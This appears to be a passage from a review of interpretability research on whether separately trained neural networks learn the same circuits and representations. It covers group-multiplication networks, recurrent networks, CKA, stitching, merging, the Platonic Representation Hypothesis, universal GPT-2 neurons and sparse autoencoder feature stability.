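Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up with 128 networks for permutations of five objects and 100 for six, and reached a different conclusion. They argue that the hidden units detect cosets. In a group of permutations, one kind of coset is all the permutations that move a particular object to a particular place. They found no evidence that the networks looked up or multiplied matrices, except in the case of the sign.

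A version with three objects shows how a unit could detect such a coset. The unit has to test whether two permutations, applied in turn, move a chosen object to a target place. The first permutation moves the object to place 1, 2 or 3 and contributes −1, 0 or 1 to the unit's input. The second permutation moves the contents of place 1, 2 or 3 to the target and contributes 1, 0 or −1. The contributions sum to zero exactly when the first permutation puts the object in the place whose contents the second moves to the target.

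If they don't cancel, the object can't end up at the target, and the network can lower the scores of all answers that put it there. One ReLU unit detects only some of these cases, so the network needs a second with the signs reversed. With enough tests for different objects and places, only one answer is left. Other types of coset allow similar tests.

For more than 99% of the hidden units in the trained networks, the input varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than over the whole group, and for most of these units it hardly varied within cosets. Removing the units that failed this test did not change accuracy in 126 of the 128 networks for five objects. Stander and colleagues also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which lets one unit do what the two units in the example do, and the error fell. They argue that there would be no reason to expect this if the networks multiplied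 matrices. They attribute the correlation between a network's scores and the traces to the fact that counting the cosets that two permutations share gives similar numbers.

Their networks also varied between seeds. Every network had some units for the permutation's sign and some that tested where the permutation sent a single object, but many also used other cosets, in a mix that varied from network to network. The case against strong universality therefore doesn't depend on the algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues proposed.

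### Combining the two readings

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that accounts for both sets of observations. It is a small set of vectors that the matrices of a representation permute. In the triangle example, the vectors are the three corners.

Suppose a hidden unit's input is the horizontal position of one corner after a permutation has moved it. This number is a weighted sum of the entries in the permutation's matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. The corner can end up in only three places, so all permutations that move it to the same place give the same number. These permutations form a coset, as Stander and colleagues had observed.

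The complete circuit has at least one unit for each pair of vectors, so at least nine for the triangle. The unit for corners 1 and 2 receives two contributions, which cancel if the combined permutation moves corner 1 to the place of corner 2. Otherwise they generally don't cancel, and if their sum is positive, the unit mainly lowers the scores of answers that make that move. The right answer avoids these penalties because the units for its own moves output zero.

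This also suggests why the standard representation was more common than standard-sign. For permutations of five objects, the smallest suitable set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for standard-sign, so complete circuits need 25 and 100 units. Wu and colleagues point out that when the representations are ranked by how often Chughtai and colleagues found them, the order follows the size of these sets rather than the number of dimensions. Limited space doesn't seem to be the whole reason, because wider networks should then learn standard-sign more often, and Chughtai and colleagues noticed no effect on which representations the networks learned when they varied the width from 32 to 256 units. A smaller circuit may be easier to find or need less total weight even when there is plenty of room.

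Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by checking whether a program could use them to guarantee a network's minimum accuracy without trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs. They trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to check every pair, but guaranteed nothing for roughly half. The coset explanation alone guaranteed nothing for any network, though Wu and colleagues caution that such a failure is not strong evidence that an explanation is wrong.

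When they inspected the networks without a guarantee, they found that many didn't fit their explanation. In some, the hidden units measured the vectors along different directions instead of a shared one. These networks also had higher errors and larger weights, which suggests training had reached a poorer solution by chance. In others, the units for some pairs of vectors were missing.

Yet all the networks they examined matched both earlier descriptions. Networks whose units combine in ways nobody has fully explained therefore also passed the tests that had seemed to show a single algorithm in every run. Wu and colleagues repeated the coset interventions on a network they knew the coset explanation could not fit, and got results in the same direction as before. Similar results on these tests therefore do not establish that two networks use the same algorithm.

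Different interpretations of the same networks can also lead researchers to count circuits differently, so they need a correct account of each run before they can decide whether two runs agree. Stander and colleagues found units that detected the cosets of one subgroup, the symmetries of a pentagon. The units did this through one five-dimensional matrix representation in some runs and through the other in the rest. Chughtai and colleagues' method would count these as different circuits, but Stander and colleagues say that they behave identically.

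### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and feeds its hidden activations back into itself. In a simple version, the activations at step t are

$$h_t = \tanh(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b)$$

where x is the current input, b is a constant, and W_h and W_x are matrices of weights. To compare two such networks, researchers need to know how their activations change over time, which they call the network's dynamics. A network might remember a number by settling into a steady state, for example, or by keeping its activations moving along a path that depends on the number.

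Neuroscientists use recurrent networks as models of brain circuits, so they have long had reason to ask how well one trained network represents others. Maheswaranathan and colleagues took up this question in a 2019 conference paper, *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021), networks trained with identical settings gave the same outputs on the training task but reached qualitatively different solutions. When the researchers simplified the dynamics, these solutions fell into a handful of classes. Hebbar and Hubinger later considered this pattern, among others, in their discussion of path dependence.

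In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) studied what makes separate runs more or less alike. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks: holding on/off values in memory, comparing a value with an earlier one, generating a sine wave, and tracking position from information about movement. They stopped each run soon after its error reached a fixed low level so that differences in training success would not distort the comparison.

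They measured variation between networks in three ways. For behaviour, they tested the networks on sequences twice as long as those in training and compared the responses. For dynamics, they used Dynamical Similarity Analysis, which compares how activations evolve rather than the shape they form at one moment. For weights, they measured the distance between two networks' W_h matrices after allowing for differences in the order of the units.

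The effects of the factors they varied were as follows.

| Change | Variation in behaviour | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Falls | Falls | Rises |
| Stronger feature learning | Rises | Falls | Rises |
| Wider network | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Sparse or low-rank structure | Falls | Falls | Falls |

They made tasks harder by adding input and output channels, lengthening the delay before a comparison, or giving the network additional goals. They explain that the dynamics become more similar because a harder task leaves fewer ways to succeed. They suggest that the weights differ more because solutions to harder tasks lie further apart and networks must move further from their random starting weights to reach them.

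Huang and Rajan scaled down the networks' output to strengthen feature learning, the "rich" training described earlier. This made the networks' dynamics more alike, which fits the effect of small starting weights in van Rossem and Saxe's theory. But the networks' behaviour on longer sequences became more varied. (Huang and Rajan describe it as more consistent in one sentence of their summary, but as more varied in the section's heading and figure caption.) They suspect that these networks fit the training task too closely. Two networks can therefore have similar dynamics during training and still respond differently to unfamiliar inputs.

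Making a network wider usually weakens feature learning, so Huang and Rajan held the strength of feature learning constant while they changed the width. Wider networks were then more consistent at all three levels. Penalties that pushed weights towards zero, or restricted activity to a few main patterns, had the same effect. They did not vary the optimizer, so variety between runs can change a great deal for reasons unrelated to the simplicity of the training rule.

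The results for weights are harder to interpret than those for dynamics. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the sign of a hidden unit's bias and of every weight into and out of the unit leaves the network's output unchanged. A distance that allows only for the order of the units would count the two networks as different. Larger weights would also increase the distance, and a penalty that shrinks them would reduce it, even if the patterns of connections stayed equally similar. The rise in weight variation on harder tasks is therefore not good evidence that the circuits vary more.

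Like the experiments on groups, this design can show which differences come from chance and how a controlled change affects them. It provides much less evidence about large models trained on text or photographs, because even the harder tasks in this study have only a few channels or goals. Many of the tasks also have exact, symmetric solutions, such as a closed loop of activations for a sine wave or a set of matrices for a group. Networks may agree because such a solution exists, or differ because symmetry makes several solutions equally good. Tasks based on natural data rarely have a short list of exact solutions, so neither the agreement nor the variety will necessarily carry over to them.

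Within a single task, some parts of the solution can be more consistent across training runs than others. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes networks that switch between rhythms of different speeds. In most runs, the group of units that produced the theta rhythm remained relatively independent of the other groups, but the networks' overall internal structure varied. Analysing only one run would not have revealed which parts were typical.

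Standard training may also find only some of a task's possible solutions. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), researchers trained networks one after another and penalised each new one if a linear formula could predict the earlier networks' activity from its own. The later networks still solved the tasks, which were typical of those in neuroscience, but they stored information in patterns of activity that moved over time instead of in steady or slowly changing states. They sometimes did better than the usual solutions on difficult inputs unlike those in training.

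The tasks have other solutions, so the tasks alone can't explain why the usual ones are similar. Something in ordinary training makes the usual solutions more likely. It could be gradient descent, the starting weights or the architecture, and the results with the penalty don't distinguish between these causes.

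## Comparing whole representations across networks

For modular addition and group multiplication, researchers could work out some of the possible solutions in advance and then look for them in each network. Nobody has a list of possible solutions for recognising photographs or predicting text, so researchers comparing larger networks often start with whole layers and measure how similarly two networks represent the same inputs.

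### CKA and nearest neighbours

To compute linear CKA, a researcher feeds the same inputs to both networks and records the activations φ of a layer in one and σ of a layer in the other. The score is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(\varphi,\sigma)=\frac{\lVert \mathrm{Cov}(\varphi,\sigma)\rVert_F^2}{\lVert \mathrm{Cov}(\varphi)\rVert_F\;\lVert \mathrm{Cov}(\sigma)\rVert_F}$$

Cov(φ, σ) is a table of how each unit in one layer varies with each unit in the other, and Cov(φ) and Cov(σ) are the same kind of table for units within a single layer. The bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

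Two networks can have a high score even if they use different algorithms, as the two small networks for the absolute value of x show. For the inputs −1, 0 and 1, the hidden activations are (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0) in network A, and (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2) in network B. Once each unit's average is subtracted, the squared entries add up to 23/9 for the table between the networks, 10/9 for A and 58/9 for B. (Dividing by the number of inputs would not change the result.) The score is 23/9 divided by the square root of 10/9 × 58/9, or about 0.96. Over the whole range from −1 to 1, it is 0.97.

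Nearest-neighbour overlap is a looser measure. For each input, the researcher lists the k inputs with the closest activations in each network and calculates the fraction that appear on both lists. If the networks share three of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours, the overlap is 0.3. The score is the average overlap across all inputs. The measure ignores how far away the neighbours are and how the other inputs are arranged.

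### Stitching

Another approach tests whether one network can use another's representation. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced this method, called stitching, in 2015, and *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) extended it. Bansal et al. joined the first layers of one trained network to the remaining layers of another and trained only the single simple layer between them. The stitching penalty is the test error of the combined network minus that of the network that supplied the later layers.

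The connecting layer has to be simple because a powerful one could learn much of the task itself. In most of the image networks, the connecting layer could mix the channels at each position in the image but couldn't move information between positions. As a check, Bansal and colleagues stitched the early layers of an untrained network to a trained one. The penalty was high, especially when the untrained network supplied most of the layers.

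In their main experiment, they trained pairs of networks with different seeds on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The architectures included a vision transformer and ResNets of different widths and depths. Wherever they joined a pair, the error rose by no more than about 3%. The result was similar when the two networks were trained on separate sets of photographs. CKA scores were inconsistent for networks that differed only in their starting weights, and could fall to 0.

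Bansal and colleagues conjectured that nearly all the solutions SGD reaches on natural data can be stitched together in this way, and described this as a bias of SGD. But their experiments included no fundamentally different optimizer, so the similarity could equally come from the architecture or the data. Liu and colleagues had shown in 2020 that SGD, when started from unfavourable weights, can reach solutions that fit the training data perfectly but do badly on new data.

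Changing how the networks learned made surprisingly little difference. Some networks learned from ImageNet photographs without labels, except for a simple classifier trained on labels at the end. Stitching them to a supervised network raised the error by at most 5%. In a smaller version on CIFAR-10, stitching never raised the error by more than 3%, although CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer. Another network had only learned to tell animals from objects, yet the first half of its layers worked as well in a ten-class network as that network's own. The first half of a network trained on entirely random labels did not work as well.

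Stitching can also show that one representation is better than another, which a symmetric score like CKA can't. Early layers from a network trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000 when stitched into it. Layers from a wide network also improved a narrow one, but not the other way round.

A low penalty is still weak evidence of a shared circuit. The hidden layers of the two absolute-value networks are linearly equivalent on the training range, so a linear connecting layer could join them with no penalty on that range. Stitching also measures only what the later layers need. Bansal and colleagues count this as an advantage, since adding 1,000 useless random units to a layer would lower its CKA score but needn't affect stitching. For the same reason, though, the early layers could contain extra circuits that the test would never detect.

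### Merging

Merging is stricter because it compares networks unit by unit. A researcher takes two networks with the same architecture, reorders the units of one so that each lines up with the most similar unit in the other, and averages the two sets of weights. If the networks do the same thing in the same way, the average should work about as well as the originals. Any rise in error along the straight line between the two sets of weights is called a barrier.

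Averaging the weights of network A with those of a copy whose two hidden units are swapped gives a network that returns 0 for every input, because the incoming weights are 1 and −1 in the original and −1 and 1 in the copy. If the copy's units are first reordered to match, averaging gives network A again. Averaging networks A and B fails with either order of the units. One order gives 1.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5, which returns 2 instead of 1 at x = 1, and the other gives 0.5 for every input. This failure reveals a difference between A and B that CKA and stitching largely did not detect.

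Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues popularised this approach in 2022 with a method called Git Re-Basin. They merged separately trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with no barrier, but only when the networks were very wide. Narrower ones did worse. Width may help because each unit in a wide layer has more possible matches in the other network, so a close one is more likely. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed an example in which no reordering removes the barrier.

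Reordering alone isn't enough for transformers, because one can also rotate the residual stream without changing the output. In 2024 Neha Verma and Maha Elbayad matched the units and attention heads of separately trained text transformers, which lowered the barrier compared with plain averaging but didn't eliminate it. Alexander Theus and colleagues reported in 2025 that allowing for a wider range of symmetries gave low or even zero barriers between vision transformers and between GPT-2 models. Such results are better evidence for strong universality than a high CKA score, but they don't identify what the matched parts compute, and they apply only to networks with the same architecture. Averaging several fine-tuned copies of one model is much easier, but its success is weak evidence here because the copies began with the same trained weights.

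### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) introduced the hypothesis behind the theorem about linear networks discussed earlier. The hypothesis is that large networks come to represent data alike because they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and a network that learns enough from either should recover the same underlying structure.

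"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 image networks, most of them ResNets and the rest vision transformers. It counted how many of 19 image-classification tasks each network could solve. Then, for each of 1,000 photographs, it measured how much any two networks agreed on the ten most similar photographs. The networks that solved the most tasks were the most similar to each other, while weaker ones varied more. But most of the ResNets had learned from different datasets, many made up of artificial images, so the weaker networks may have differed because of their unusual training data rather than because they were weak.

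Huh and colleagues also compared language models with image networks. They took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions, gave the images to vision transformers and the captions to language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, and measured how much each image's neighbours overlapped with its caption's. They compared all pairs of layers and kept the highest score. Better language models were more similar to the image networks, and the relationship was roughly linear. Longer captions, which contain more of the information in the image, also raised the overlap.

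The highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, meaning that, on average, the networks agreed on 1.6 of an input's ten nearest neighbours. With 1,024 inputs, chance agreement would be about 0.01, so the similarity is real. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a sign of important differences.

### Three proposed causes

Huh and colleagues offer three explanations for convergence. The first is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more varied data narrows the representations a network can learn. The second is that, if there is one best representation, two small networks may lack the capacity to reach it and each miss it in a different way, while two large ones can both come close. The third is simplicity bias, which they expect to be stronger in larger networks and to lead those networks to the same simple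 solutions.

None of these depends on SGD being a short rule. The number of tasks is a property of the data and the objective, and capacity is a property of the architecture. Simplicity bias could come from the optimizer, but in *Parsimonious Principles of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Huh argues that the architecture itself favours simple solutions. He trained ReLU networks of different depths to imitate linear functions of different rank, meaning the number of independent directions in the output. Shallow networks learned them all, but deep ones had more difficulty as the rank increased. Depth made the difference, since the same kind of training rule was used throughout, though Huh notes that a better optimizer might have let the deep networks fit these functions too. The experiment measured how well networks fitted their targets, not whether separate runs used the same circuits.

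The hypothesis also comes with a mathematical argument for an idealised case. Suppose a network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. Under certain conditions, the best possible network represents two observations a and b so that

$$f(a)\cdot f(b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + \text{constant}$$

The fraction compares how often a and b occur together with how often they would by chance. If each has a probability of 0.1 and they occur together with probability 0.02, the fraction is 2 and its logarithm is about 0.69. If every event corresponds to exactly one image and one sentence, these probabilities are the same for images and text, so both networks should learn the same geometry.

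Like the identifiability results, this argument doesn't depend on the optimizer or determine which circuits compute f. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that its assumptions are strict. For example, a photograph can't convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a sentence can't convey everything about seeing a total solar eclipse.

### The Aristotelian reanalysis

Huh and colleagues found only a weak trend when they first tried CKA, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that the link between performance and similarity holds only for nearest-neighbour overlap. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that raw CKA scores rise with model size, but they attribute most of the rise to two statistical effects.

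The first effect comes from width, because unrelated layers have more accidental correlations when they are wider. For layers of d independent random units tested on n inputs, the expected CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.5 for 1,024 units and about 0.89 for 8,192. Chance agreement between k nearest neighbours is k/(n − 1) at any width, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs.

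Depth also inflates scores, because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs and two 40-layer networks have 1,600, so the highest score arising by chance will tend to be larger for the deeper networks.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling which image goes with which caption and rerunning the whole analysis, many times over. They set the new zero at the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed, and rescale so that a perfect match still scores 1. For example, if the raw score is 0.6 and the new zero is set at 0.5, the calibrated score is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

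They applied this to 204 pairs of language and image models. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that focuses on distances between nearby inputs showed no similarity after calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks' representations are converging on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and describe it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis rather than a refutation.

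*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes the restriction to local neighbourhoods. It also compares minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs with the shortest total length of links. Each tree depends on all the inputs, so networks with matching trees might share some global structure even if the distances between inputs differ.

### A general theory of the hypotheses

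*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) argues that these studies disagree largely because they use criteria of different strength. If two networks agree on all distances, they also agree on the order of the distances, and therefore on every set of neighbours and on the spanning tree, but the reverse doesn't hold. Neighbour sets and spanning trees are both weak criteria, and neither determines the other. The Platonic hypothesis claims that networks agree on all distances, but the evidence for it comes from one of the weakest criteria.

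Shi and colleagues also found that calibration can create a misleading trend. If the best raw score rises from 0.5 in a small model to 0.6 in a large one while the chance threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the calibrated score falls from about 0.29 to 0.2. When researchers calibrate the best match among many layers, the threshold tends to come from the layers with the highest chance scores, which needn't be the layers that matched best. For the first LLaMA models, calibration changed a positive trend with size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). Calibration didn't reverse the trend when they prepared the activations as in the original Platonic study and compared fixed layers, either in the middle or at the end. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

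Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave*, another 2026 study, found that the overlap collapses on much larger test sets. But the ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of 1,024 inputs and 0.001% of a million, so the larger test requires agreement on much finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues found that the overlap stays fairly stable in some settings if the number of neighbours grows with the test set. They also found that about 88% of the shared links in the spanning trees connected an input to its nearest neighbour, so the trees provide little additional evidence of global structure.

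Their theory also covers separate training runs. In a linear autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, gradient flow from different random starting weights almost always leaves CKA between the runs below 1, however much data there is. Weight decay removes the difference, much as it did in the earlier two-input example.

The training objective can have a similar effect. Shi and colleagues compared two objectives that both teach a network which inputs belong together. In their idealised model, one leads to squared distances D, and the other to

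$$g(D) = 2\left(1-e^{-D/2t}\right)$$

where t is a temperature that sets how sharply the data distinguish close pairs from distant ones. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become about 1.26 and 1.73. The order is the same, so the neighbours are too, but the larger distance is now only 1.37 times the smaller one instead of twice as large. Two networks could therefore learn the same relationships and still get a CKA score below 1. Experiments confirmed the main predictions in these simplified models, but results from trained networks that didn't meet the assumptions contradicted several of them.

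### Similarity and accuracy

Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, found that networks do not always become more alike as they get better, contrary to what the Platonic hypothesis suggests. They trained identical networks on separate samples from the same source and measured how well an input's neighbours in one network predicted its neighbours in the other.

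For a two-layer linear network, they calculated the similarity exactly under some simplifying assumptions. Let α be the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions, and let S be the strength of the signal relative to the noise in the labels. The correlation between the two learned representations is

$$\rho = \begin{cases} \dfrac{S}{S+\frac{1}{\alpha-1}} & \text{if } \alpha>1\\[3ex] \dfrac{\alpha S}{S+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}} & \text{if } \alpha<1\end{cases}$$

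With S = 5, the correlation is 0.36 at α = 0.5, drops to zero at α = 1, and rises to 0.83 at α = 2. At α = 1, the network has just enough freedom to fit every training label, including the noise. The sample then barely covers some directions in the data, and fitting the noise along them requires very large weights. Since each sample has different noise, the two networks learn unrelated representations.

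Similarity also dipped, though not to zero, in ReLU networks and in image networks trained on separate parts of CIFAR-10. The two image networks started from the same weights, so the difference came from the training examples. More data can therefore make networks less alike for a while, even though the training rule doesn't change.

Networks near this point also make more errors on new data, but more accurate networks aren't always more alike. When there was plenty of data, networks trained with more signal were more alike than those trained with less, but had the same error on new data. When data were scarce, the more similar networks had higher errors. Umar and Laio compared networks trained on different data, so these results can't show how much two runs differ because of the seed alone.

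### Why similar representations can hide different circuits

Similarity scores don't directly test the computation that produces a representation or the computation that uses it. The networks that appeared to use the Clock and Pizza algorithms for modular addition all arranged numbers in circles, so a comparison of their embeddings could find a close match without detecting differences in the later computation.

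A high CKA score can also hide a difference in a small but important feature. Suppose that x₁, x₂ and x₃ vary independently and by the same amount, and that one network's layer holds (10x₁, x₂) while another's holds (10x₁, x₃). The score is 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999, because 10x₁ varies so much more than the other features. But the first network could base a decision on x₂, while the second network's layer contains no information about it. Large language models often have a few directions with very large activations, so this problem could arise in practice.

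Features that two networks share may also mean different things. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If an activation is high for horses and for cows seen on a dark night, correlation alone can't establish whether it represents horses, with occasional errors, or "horse or cow at night". The paper recommends studying how a system uses its representations in a task.

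Even untrained networks can have somewhat similar representations. A network with random weights usually produces similar activations for similar images, so two untrained networks can agree on many neighbours because they received the same inputs. Calibration by shuffling doesn't remove this agreement, since it only tests whether two representations are related at all. Comparing trained networks with untrained ones is therefore a useful additional check.

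Neuroscientists face the same difficulty when they compare networks with brains. They often fit a linear formula that predicts recorded brain activity from a network's activations, and even untrained networks can score well. Gröger and colleagues also cite work showing that formulas with many adjustable values can inflate these scores and fail to identify the networks that most resemble the brain. An untrained network has learned no circuits, so its score must come from its architecture, its inputs or the flexibility of the formula.

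## Matching single features across training runs

To find which features two networks share, researchers take single neurons or directions in one network and look for counterparts in the other. A similarity score for a whole layer doesn't show which features match.

### Vision networks

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained the same image network four times on ImageNet from different random starting weights. The four copies were almost equally accurate (58.65% to 58.84%). Li and colleagues then calculated the correlation between each unit in one copy and every unit in the same layer of another. A correlation of 1 means two units' activations rise and fall together across the test photographs, even if the activations differ in scale.

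Li and colleagues paired the units in two ways: one allowed several units to share a partner, and the other gave every unit its own. Most units had the same partner under both methods, but where the partners differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that the copies may use different numbers of units to represent the same thing. If one copy uses six units for faces and the other uses five, one-to-one pairing leaves one of the six with an almost unrelated partner.

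In the first layer, 17% of units had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third and 92% in the fourth, then fell to 75% in the fifth. Most units beyond the second layer therefore had no close partner.

A unit without a counterpart may still encode something that several units in the other copy encode together. Li and colleagues tested this by predicting each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other copy, with a penalty that favoured using only a few. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 units predicted a unit almost as well as all 256 did. When they grouped first-layer units that predicted each other, they found small clusters, such as four units in each copy that appeared to span the same four-dimensional space. They conclude that separate runs learn many of the same small subspaces but divide them among their units differently.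 But from the third layer on, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, either because the copies differed there or because the fitting procedure failed.

In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues speculatively proposed that features and circuits recur across many kinds of network. The best-known examples are curve detectors, which respond to curved edges at a particular angle, and high-low frequency detectors, which respond where fine detail borders on a smooth area. Researchers recognised these examples in well-known image networks, but did not count how often features recurred across retrained copies of one network. The networks differed in architecture as well as starting weights, which makes the recurrence more impressive. But searching for familiar features can't establish what share of all features recur, and edges and curves are useful to any network that learns from photographs.

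### Neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, counted recurring neurons in five copies of GPT-2 that differ only in their random seeds. They recorded every neuron's activations over 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron in the first copy, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four.

With tens of thousands of candidates, some will correlate with a neuron even if single neurons have no special role. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after replacing the neurons in each layer with random mixtures of them. They defined a neuron's excess correlation as

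$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\Big)$$

where ρ is the correlation of neuron i with neuron j of copy m, and ρ̄ is its correlation with a random mixture. A neuron counted as universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. For example, a neuron with an average best correlation of 0.8 and a baseline of 0.2 has an excess of 0.6 and passes.

In GPT-2 medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 small and about 1.3% in a model from Pythia, a family of open language models. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principle determines where to set the threshold. The neurons that passed tended to have a close match in every copy, since their best and worst correlations among the four copies differed by only 0.105 on average. So every run seems to learn the same small core of neurons, rather than each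 pair of runs sharing a different set by chance.

Most of these neurons have a function that people can describe. The most common type responds to one particular word or part of a word. Others respond to a single letter and to tokens that start with it, and these recurred for 18 of the 26 letters. Some neurons respond to the previous token (whether it contained a comma, for instance), the position in the text, grammatical features such as negation, or subjects such as medicine or places in Canada.

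Some neurons are easier to describe by their effect on the output. One raises or lowers the probability of the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which usually stand for years. Another makes the model less certain about the next token while hardly changing the ranking of the candidates. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed this second effect by fixing the neuron at different values, but they didn't test whether its counterparts in other copies behave the same way.

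The five copies of GPT-2 medium were more consistent in where neurons with each role appeared than in their individual neurons. In all five, neurons that raise the probability of a related set of tokens became more common after the middle layers, and neurons that lower the probability of such a set outnumbered them in the final layers. Separate training runs can therefore share a general organization, as weak universality requires, even when few of their neurons match.

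### Why neurons can hide shared features

The figure of 1% to 5% is a count of neurons, and most neurons respond to several unrelated things. Suppose two networks both encode the same four independent features, f₁ to f₄, all of equal strength. Ignoring the nonlinear function, the four neurons of network C hold

$$f_1+f_2,\quad f_1-f_2,\quad f_3+f_4,\quad f_3-f_4$$

and those of network D hold

$$f_1+f_3,\quad f_1-f_3,\quad f_2+f_4,\quad f_2-f_4$$

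Every neuron in C shares exactly one feature with every neuron in D, so all the correlations are 0.5 or −0.5. No neuron would pass the test once the baseline is subtracted. Yet both networks contain all four features, and in each, half the sum of the first two neurons equals f₁.

The universal neurons in GPT-2 fit this explanation. They were usually inactive and occasionally very active, as we would expect if each responded to one specific thing. Gurnee and colleagues take the low percentage as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit of analysis for most of what a network does. The count can also overstate how much the networks share, because many universal neurons are near-duplicates. In one model, 105 of them responded to the marker at the start of a text.

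### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to recover the separate features from the mixture. It rewrites a list of activations x as a few active entries z from a large dictionary of candidate features, then rebuilds x from them. A common version computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b))\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

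where TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights to bring x̂ as close to x as possible. The encoder, W_enc, determines which features are active, and each column of the decoder, W_dec, is the direction of one feature. If f₁ to f₄ are rarely active together, an SAE could find a direction for each of them in both C and D, and researchers could then match the features instead of the neurons.

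However, an SAE also starts from random weights, so two SAEs with different seeds may produce different dictionaries for the same network. Two copies of the network trained with different seeds may also have different features. If a researcher trains one SAE on each copy and the dictionaries disagree, the disagreement could come from the SAEs or from the networks. Comparing two SAEs trained on the same network shows how much disagreement to expect from the SAEs alone.

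That disagreement can be large. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs learn different features even from the same data. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) measured how the disagreement changes with dictionary size. They trained pairs of SAEs with different seeds on one fixed Google embedding model, which turns a text into a list of 3,072 numbers. They counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

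| Features in the dictionary | Active entries per text (k) | Features with a match in the second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 (91.8%) |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 (87.0%) |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 (54.5%) |

The share of features that matched fell as the dictionary grew, but the number that matched rose from 470 to 17,856. Dictionary size may not be the only cause of the fall, because k also doubled in the last row.

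Peng and colleagues think that models build their representations from a fixed set of "atomic" features, and that larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common. This would explain how dictionaries can be unstable even if the underlying features are stable. They found that about 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072. In the larger dictionaries they tested, common features were also more likely than rare ones to have such matches. Both results fit the theory, but neither proves that atomic features exist.

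The size of the dictionary also affects which features a researcher sees. In the 4,096-entry dictionary, one feature responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films, while the largest dictionary had separate features for them. A broad feature can also disappear as the dictionary grows and then return. A small dictionary had a feature for words beginning with "a", a medium one had only narrower features for beginnings such as "ab" and "ap", and the largest had both kinds. A researcher comparing two models with medium-sized dictionaries might conclude that neither had the broad feature. But the broad feature did not disappear when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use more active entries.

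The choice of matching rule seems to matter less. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares choosing the closest partner for each feature with enforcing one-to-one pairs, and reports that the two rules give nearly identical sets of matched features.

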